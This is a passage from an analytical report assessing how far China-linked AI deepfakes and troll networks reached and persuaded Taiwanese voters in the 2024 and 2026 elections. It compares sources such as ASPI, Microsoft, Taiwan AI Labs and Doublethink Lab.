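Lawmakers made the procedure narrow partly to protect free speech. Lin, who wants it reformed, describes a case that shows why reform is difficult. In July 2026, Wei Chun-yu, a satirist and former KMT official, narrated a video about contaminated cooking oil in an imitation of President Lai's voice. Police visited him within two days. They said they only wanted to verify facts, but the KMT accused the government of trying to censor him. A law that lets the police decide what counts as deception would be more dangerous if it applied all year round. In the United States, a federal judge permanently blocked a broader California law in August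 2025 because it violated the First Amendment.

The 2023 amendments also introduced prison terms of up to seven years for making or distributing deepfakes to influence an election. The older offence of spreading election falsehoods has at least led to convictions. In a case from the 2024 presidential race (*113年度選上訴字第16號*), the Taichung branch of Taiwan's High Court convicted two people of spreading falsehoods for profit on the instructions of an "infiltration source", the legal term for a hostile foreign power's agents. One received nine months in prison and the other a suspended sentence of six months. Both were within reach of Taiwan's courts, unlike operators in mainland China.

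## How many people it reached and whether it changed minds

Microsoft and ASPI both concluded that the AI content had achieved little, but neither had measured voters' opinions. Microsoft wrote in April 2024 that the impact of such material on audiences "remains low", though it "may prove effective down the line". Five days after the vote, ASPI judged that China's influence operations had probably had minimal impact on the result.

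### The case for a small effect

Microsoft gave a specific reason for low impact only in the case of the Terry Gou recording, which YouTube acted on before many people saw it. Its more general remark about low impact comes from a passage about upcoming elections in India, South Korea and the United States, so it is a judgement about Chinese AI content overall rather than a finding about Taiwan. ASPI mainly credited Taiwan's civil society, and gave some credit to the government for warning the public and cracking down on fake polls. It also said the effect was hard to assess and wanted more research on how particular stories had influenced people. Austin Wang's study, the only one of a single fake, found no significant effect on public opinion overall.

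The election result fits these judgements, since Beijing did not get the outcome it wanted. Lai won with 40% of the vote, against 33% for Hou and 26% for Ko, according to Dartmouth's *Misinformation Swirled During Taiwan's 2024 Elections* (2024).

Nobody knows how Lai would have done without the operation. If it had moved two percentage points of the vote from Lai to Hou, Lai would still have won. His rivals split almost 60% of the vote, and he might well have lost to a joint opposition ticket.

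The DPP also lost its majority in the legislature. ASPI thought Beijing's amplification of attacks on the party might have contributed, but that dissatisfaction with domestic policy and the cost of living was a more likely cause. Lin Ching-yi, the legislative candidate Spamouflage accounts had insulted, lost her seat to a KMT challenger. Neither her defeat nor Lai's victory is good evidence of whether the operation worked.

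According to the German Marshall Fund, the Taiwan FactCheck Center found that cheapfakes made without AI, such as doctored official documents and misleading footage, outnumbered deepfakes. This count doesn't measure how many people saw them, and one successful deepfake could reach more people than dozens of cheapfakes. Still, the false stories with the largest reported audiences did not obviously need AI. Some YouTube and TikTok videos of purported eyewitness accounts of vote-rigging drew millions of views.

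### What 1.87% measures

Taiwan AI Labs' *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) covers the campaign week from 30 December to 6 January. The organisation attributed 41,733 of 2,232,393 items of online discussion, or 1.87%, to 3,495 accounts that it classed as trolls.

It is unclear exactly what these figures count, because the table calls them "community volume", which could include posts and shares. A later passage explicitly counts comments and gives smaller totals, 35,895 out of 1,488,050, or 2.41%. The share is about 2% either way, but that is a share of what people wrote, not what they read. Some troll accounts commented early under videos, so more people were likely to see their comments.

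The figure doesn't measure Spamouflage, because Taiwan AI Labs identified trolls by their behaviour, such as acting together and repeating comments far more than ordinary users do, rather than by who ran them. The Facebook group that shared the most links in the preceding months mainly criticised the Chinese Communist Party. Other fake accounts promoted Taiwan's government and the DPP. On TikTok, the most active group mostly posted laughing emojis, attacks on the DPP and calls to vote for Ko.

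It also doesn't measure AI content, since people can type or paste such comments by hand. The report covers the "Secret History" videos separately.

The average also combines pages with very different shares of troll comments. Taiwan AI Labs found that troll groups wrote about 21% of the comments on Tsai's Facebook page and 7% of those on Lai's, but less than 3% on Ko's and less than 2% on Hou's.

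Two groups with about 600 accounts in total wrote 81% of the troll comments on Tsai's page. Trolls wrote only a small share of the overall discussion, but someone who judged the public mood from that page could have been quite misled.

### Niven's objection

Tim Niven of Doublethink Lab argues in *How Taiwan Should Combat China's Information War* (2024) that researchers should look at what people have come to believe rather than at the election result. He says defeating the DPP is only one of Beijing's aims. Beijing also wants to make its own system attractive, persuade people that resistance is futile because allies won't help, and weaken their trust in democracy. For example, a steady supply of small stories about corruption may convince people over several years that their government is inherently corrupt.

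Before the election, Doublethink Lab polled a representative sample of Taiwanese voters on whether they agreed with claims that its researchers had seen Beijing promote.

| Subject | KMT voters | TPP voters |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is untrustworthy and wants to exploit Taiwan | Clear majority agreed | Slimmer majority agreed |
| Taiwan's government is the main producer of misinformation | Clear majority agreed | Clear majority agreed |
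| Taiwan's democracy | Clear majority dissatisfied | Slim majority dissatisfied |
| The electoral system | 57% distrusted it | 66% trusted it |

Voters as a whole were satisfied with democracy and trusted elections, so the distrust was concentrated among opposition supporters. Niven suspected that the 66% figure for the TPP was soon out of date, because claims of electoral fraud gained traction among its voters after the party lost. The German Marshall Fund, by contrast, says the fraud stories did not erode confidence more broadly. Both could be right if the stories mainly influenced TPP supporters.

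The poll also asked people whether they had changed their vote and why. Those who had switched from the DPP to the KMT or TPP most often cited a conspiracy theory that DPP corruption had led to citizens receiving dangerous Taiwanese-made vaccines. Niven counts this as a tangible effect on voting. But people don't always report their own motives reliably, and voters who were already tired of the DPP might have named the most familiar scandal. Niven does not give the sample size or say how many people switched.

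It is even harder to tell whether the vaccine story changed minds. People who believed it tended to be much less satisfied with Taiwan's democracy (a correlation of -0.62). The story might have made them dissatisfied, but dislike of the DPP could also have led them both to believe the story and to be dissatisfied.

The story came partly from Taiwanese politicians. On 2 January KMT legislators held a press conference about DPP members who owned shares in the vaccine's maker. Taiwan AI Labs saw troll groups take up the issue on the forum PTT, and Chinese state media repeated it the next day. The poll can't show how many people would have believed the story without China's help. Niven acknowledges that Beijing increasingly lets local people start stories and then amplifies them. He concludes that Beijing "likely bears significant responsibility" for changes in attitudes. This is plausible, but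 the poll didn't test it.

In a poll by the Taiwan Information Environment Research Center, more than half of TikTok users in Taiwan thought that Tsai's pro-American policy had provoked China, compared with 38% of non-users, the German Marshall Fund reports. TikTok may have changed their minds, or people who already held that opinion may have been more likely to use it.

Any change in opinion is even harder to attribute to AI, because Niven reports no question about AI videos, and the vaccine dispute dates from the pandemic, before Graphika found Spamouflage's first AI presenters.

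### Why the operation did so badly

One likely reason is that the accounts were too new to have real followers. Taiwan AI Labs found that most of the YouTube accounts behind the "Secret History" videos were created between 5 and 8 January and had posted nothing else. Their videos would probably have drawn few viewers however good they were.

Fast removal may also have helped, at least on YouTube. X was much slower. ASPI found that it had suspended only one in seven of the X accounts that Meta had publicly tied to another China-based network. If removal were the main reason for the weak result, Spamouflage should have done better on X, but no published view counts exist to test this. Taiwan's deepfake law played no part, since Lin found that nobody had used it. Platform enforcement may also have changed which methods operators tried. FPRI's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against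 Taiwan* (2026) reports that from 2022, as platforms acted against coordinated accounts, China relied on fewer content farms, which are websites that produce cheap articles in bulk.

ASPI gave most credit to groups such as the Taiwan FactCheck Center, Cofacts and Doublethink Lab, which often investigated false stories before the government could respond. In one case Li described, a speaker who sounded like Lai called himself "immoral Lai" and said the DPP was full of scandals. The FactCheck Center sent the recording to forensic experts, who found that it was synthetic.

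But fact-checks can't explain why hardly anyone watched a video. They matter more for stories that had already spread, such as the fake letter from Gou. Much of the praise for Taiwan's civil society groups also comes from accounts based on the groups' own presentations. Niven, who works for one of these groups, is less satisfied and compares debunking a story after it has spread to "doing autopsies". He says corrections need to reach apolitical people, TPP voters and less partisan KMT voters.

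Many voters may also have been hard to persuade. The German Marshall Fund attributes the failure partly to existing public opinion and the KMT's limited popularity, and Niven notes that fewer than 10% of people in Taiwan consider China trustworthy. The study described by Dartmouth found that misinformation about relations with the United States was most prominent in China-friendly groups, whose members were probably already inclined to believe it.

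Researchers can't separate these explanations by studying a single election, because all of them applied at once. A video from an unknown channel would probably have failed even without YouTube's removals or Taiwan's fact-checkers. Researchers would need cases where the conditions differed, such as the same video posted by new accounts and by established ones, or removed from one platform but not another.

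Spamouflage probably did badly mainly because its accounts lacked followers. Its English-language "Wolf News" videos had done just as badly, and Taiwan's fact-checkers and Taiwanese opinions about Beijing were irrelevant to those.

### AI content that found an audience

Other operations show that AI content can succeed. In late 2023, ASPI found a network of YouTube channels that used AI voiceovers to promote claims, including that China was winning its technology war with the United States. ASPI considered the network similar to Spamouflage but distinct from it.

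More evidence came from Taiwan's local elections of 28 November 2026. The fact-checking team BBC Verify and the Taiwanese news outlet The Reporter investigated a China-linked network that made deepfakes of DPP politicians. Hung Sheng-fei's *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (2026) summarises their findings. On 4 December, CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reported Doublethink Lab's findings about accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based platform.

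DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) describes Spamouflage posts that were more sophisticated and used AI-generated pictures but still attracted little interest from real Tibetans.

| Campaign | Reported operator | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube channels with AI voiceovers, late 2023 | China-based network distinct from Spamouflage (ASPI) | Just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers |
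| Over 500 fake videos, from May 2025 | China-linked network, with some accounts tied to a company called "Borderless" (Hung Sheng-fei) | Tens of millions of views |
| Threads accounts, 2026 elections | Suspected to be China-linked (CNA) | Over 25 million views for posts from 100 accounts |
| Posts on the Tibetan exile elections, April 2026 | Spamouflage (DFRLab) | Little organic interest |

These figures are for views rather than people, and operators can buy fake views. The 100 Threads accounts averaged at least 250,000 views each, but they may not be typical of the rest. Even with a large allowance for these problems, the audiences were much larger than any Google or Graphika had reported for Spamouflage before 2024.

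The 2026 deepfakes were also more entertaining than videos of a newsreader reading a 318-page book aloud. They put Lai in a McDonald's uniform, added Tsai to a popular dance and showed Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, in a classroom fight with a KMT politician. The most widely shared one put Shen's face on a man taking drugs. Chen reported on 8 November that Taiwanese fact-checkers had identified it as a deepfake. Shen denied the claim of drug use and took legal action. More than half of the network's views came in the last four months before the vote.

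The BBC and The Reporter based their attribution partly on the accounts' working hours, their listed locations and their use of simplified characters while claiming to be in Taiwan. Taiwan's National Security Bureau, its main intelligence agency, had previously accused "Borderless" of influence operations. "Borderless" may be the Boundless Group, a company in the Chinese city of Qinhuangdao, but the similar English names do not prove this. An expert quoted by Wen and Shih said Boundless used AI to rewrite Chinese articles in Taiwanese style and spread them through non-political pages. This evidence does not identify the network as Spamouflage.

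Taiwanese officials had separately flagged nearly 2,700 accounts to Meta as part of a suspected Chinese campaign, according to Reuters' *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). The News International's *Taiwan flags 2,700 China-linked Threads accounts ahead of Nov. 28 elections* (2026) adds that Meta removed the accounts and that the officials alleged there were 2,150 AI videos. The removal doesn't by itself show who ran the accounts.

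Researchers at Vanderbilt University, working with Doublethink Lab, studied how such accounts gained credibility. According to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), which relays a New York Times story, some accounts posted provocative AI-generated pictures on Instagram for months before they began posting about politics on Threads. The researchers used a tool that looks for differences in tone and wording between people and automated accounts. They found fully AI-driven accounts, conventional ones and "cyberborgs", which combined AI pictures with material from human operators.

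If they are right, these operators dealt with Spamouflage's main weakness in 2024, its lack of an audience, by building one before they needed it. AI made the false identities easier to maintain, but the operators still had to start months early.

Operators could also reach people without much AI. Jao describes a network from China, apparently run by hand, that spent about $15,000 on advertising to reach people in Taiwan. Meta reported its removal in March 2026. Some campaigns were small. NewsGuard reports that during the 2025 votes on recalling KMT legislators, Doublethink Lab found 51 China-linked accounts that posed as Taiwanese women on dating sites and posted the same anti-DPP slogan. That autumn, deepfakes appeared in the KMT's leadership race. TaiwanPlus' *AI Deepfake Sparks Debates over Chinese Interference in KMT Chair Election* quotes Jaw Shaw-kong, Hou's 2024 running mate, blaming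 Beijing on the basis of IP addresses, which are weak evidence because users can disguise them.

The National Security Bureau's count of disinformation also rose, from 2.159 million pieces in 2024 to 2.314 million in 2025, according to the Taipei Times. AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026) reported over 2.5 million in the first nine months of 2026, an increase of about 48%. That increase must be relative to the same months of 2025, because the new figure is only about 8% above the total for that whole year. The bureau counts "disputed or false" information, whether or not it involves AI, so its figures show that output increased, not that more people saw it.

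Some of the disinformation in 2026 also came from Taiwanese people. In *Tackling doubt and distrust*, Chew (2026) reports that police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by 16 November and had referred 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, for further investigation. A senior police official said it was hard to determine whether the disinformation came from China.

### Are the fears overstated?

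By April 2024, malicious use of generative AI had become the dominant topic in discussion of that year's elections, according to Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024). Taiwan's election provided some good reasons to be sceptical of this focus on AI. Spamouflage had never lacked material, so a tool that produced more of it did not solve its main problem. The German Marshall Fund also noted that malicious actors may prefer cheapfakes because they are easy to make.

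Other researchers thought the danger was growing. ASPI worried in January 2024 that Spamouflage could build large audiences with methods like those of the more successful YouTube network, especially between elections, when fewer people were watching for it. Brett Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt, said in 2026 that AI was making it easier to create identities that could earn credibility in social networks. Three months before the local elections, analysts in Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow* (2026) expected deepfakes, fake recordings and targeted interactions with voters.

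The forecast was partly right. Deepfakes and AI personas appeared in large numbers, but the Vanderbilt team found no evidence of messages tailored to people with particular views, a technique the Chinese company GoLaxy had explored.

The 2026 figures are strong evidence that voters will not ignore AI content. It is still unclear whether the content persuades anyone, because no published study has compared similar voters who did and did not see it.

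Experts Chew interviewed doubted that changing votes was always the aim, and said disinformation could even take the form of fake support. In October 2026, posters praising Shen's rising popularity spread across Facebook fan pages, and a city councillor from another party suggested that Shen's campaign had paid for them. The posters gave voters a reason to doubt whether Shen's support was real, regardless of who made them.
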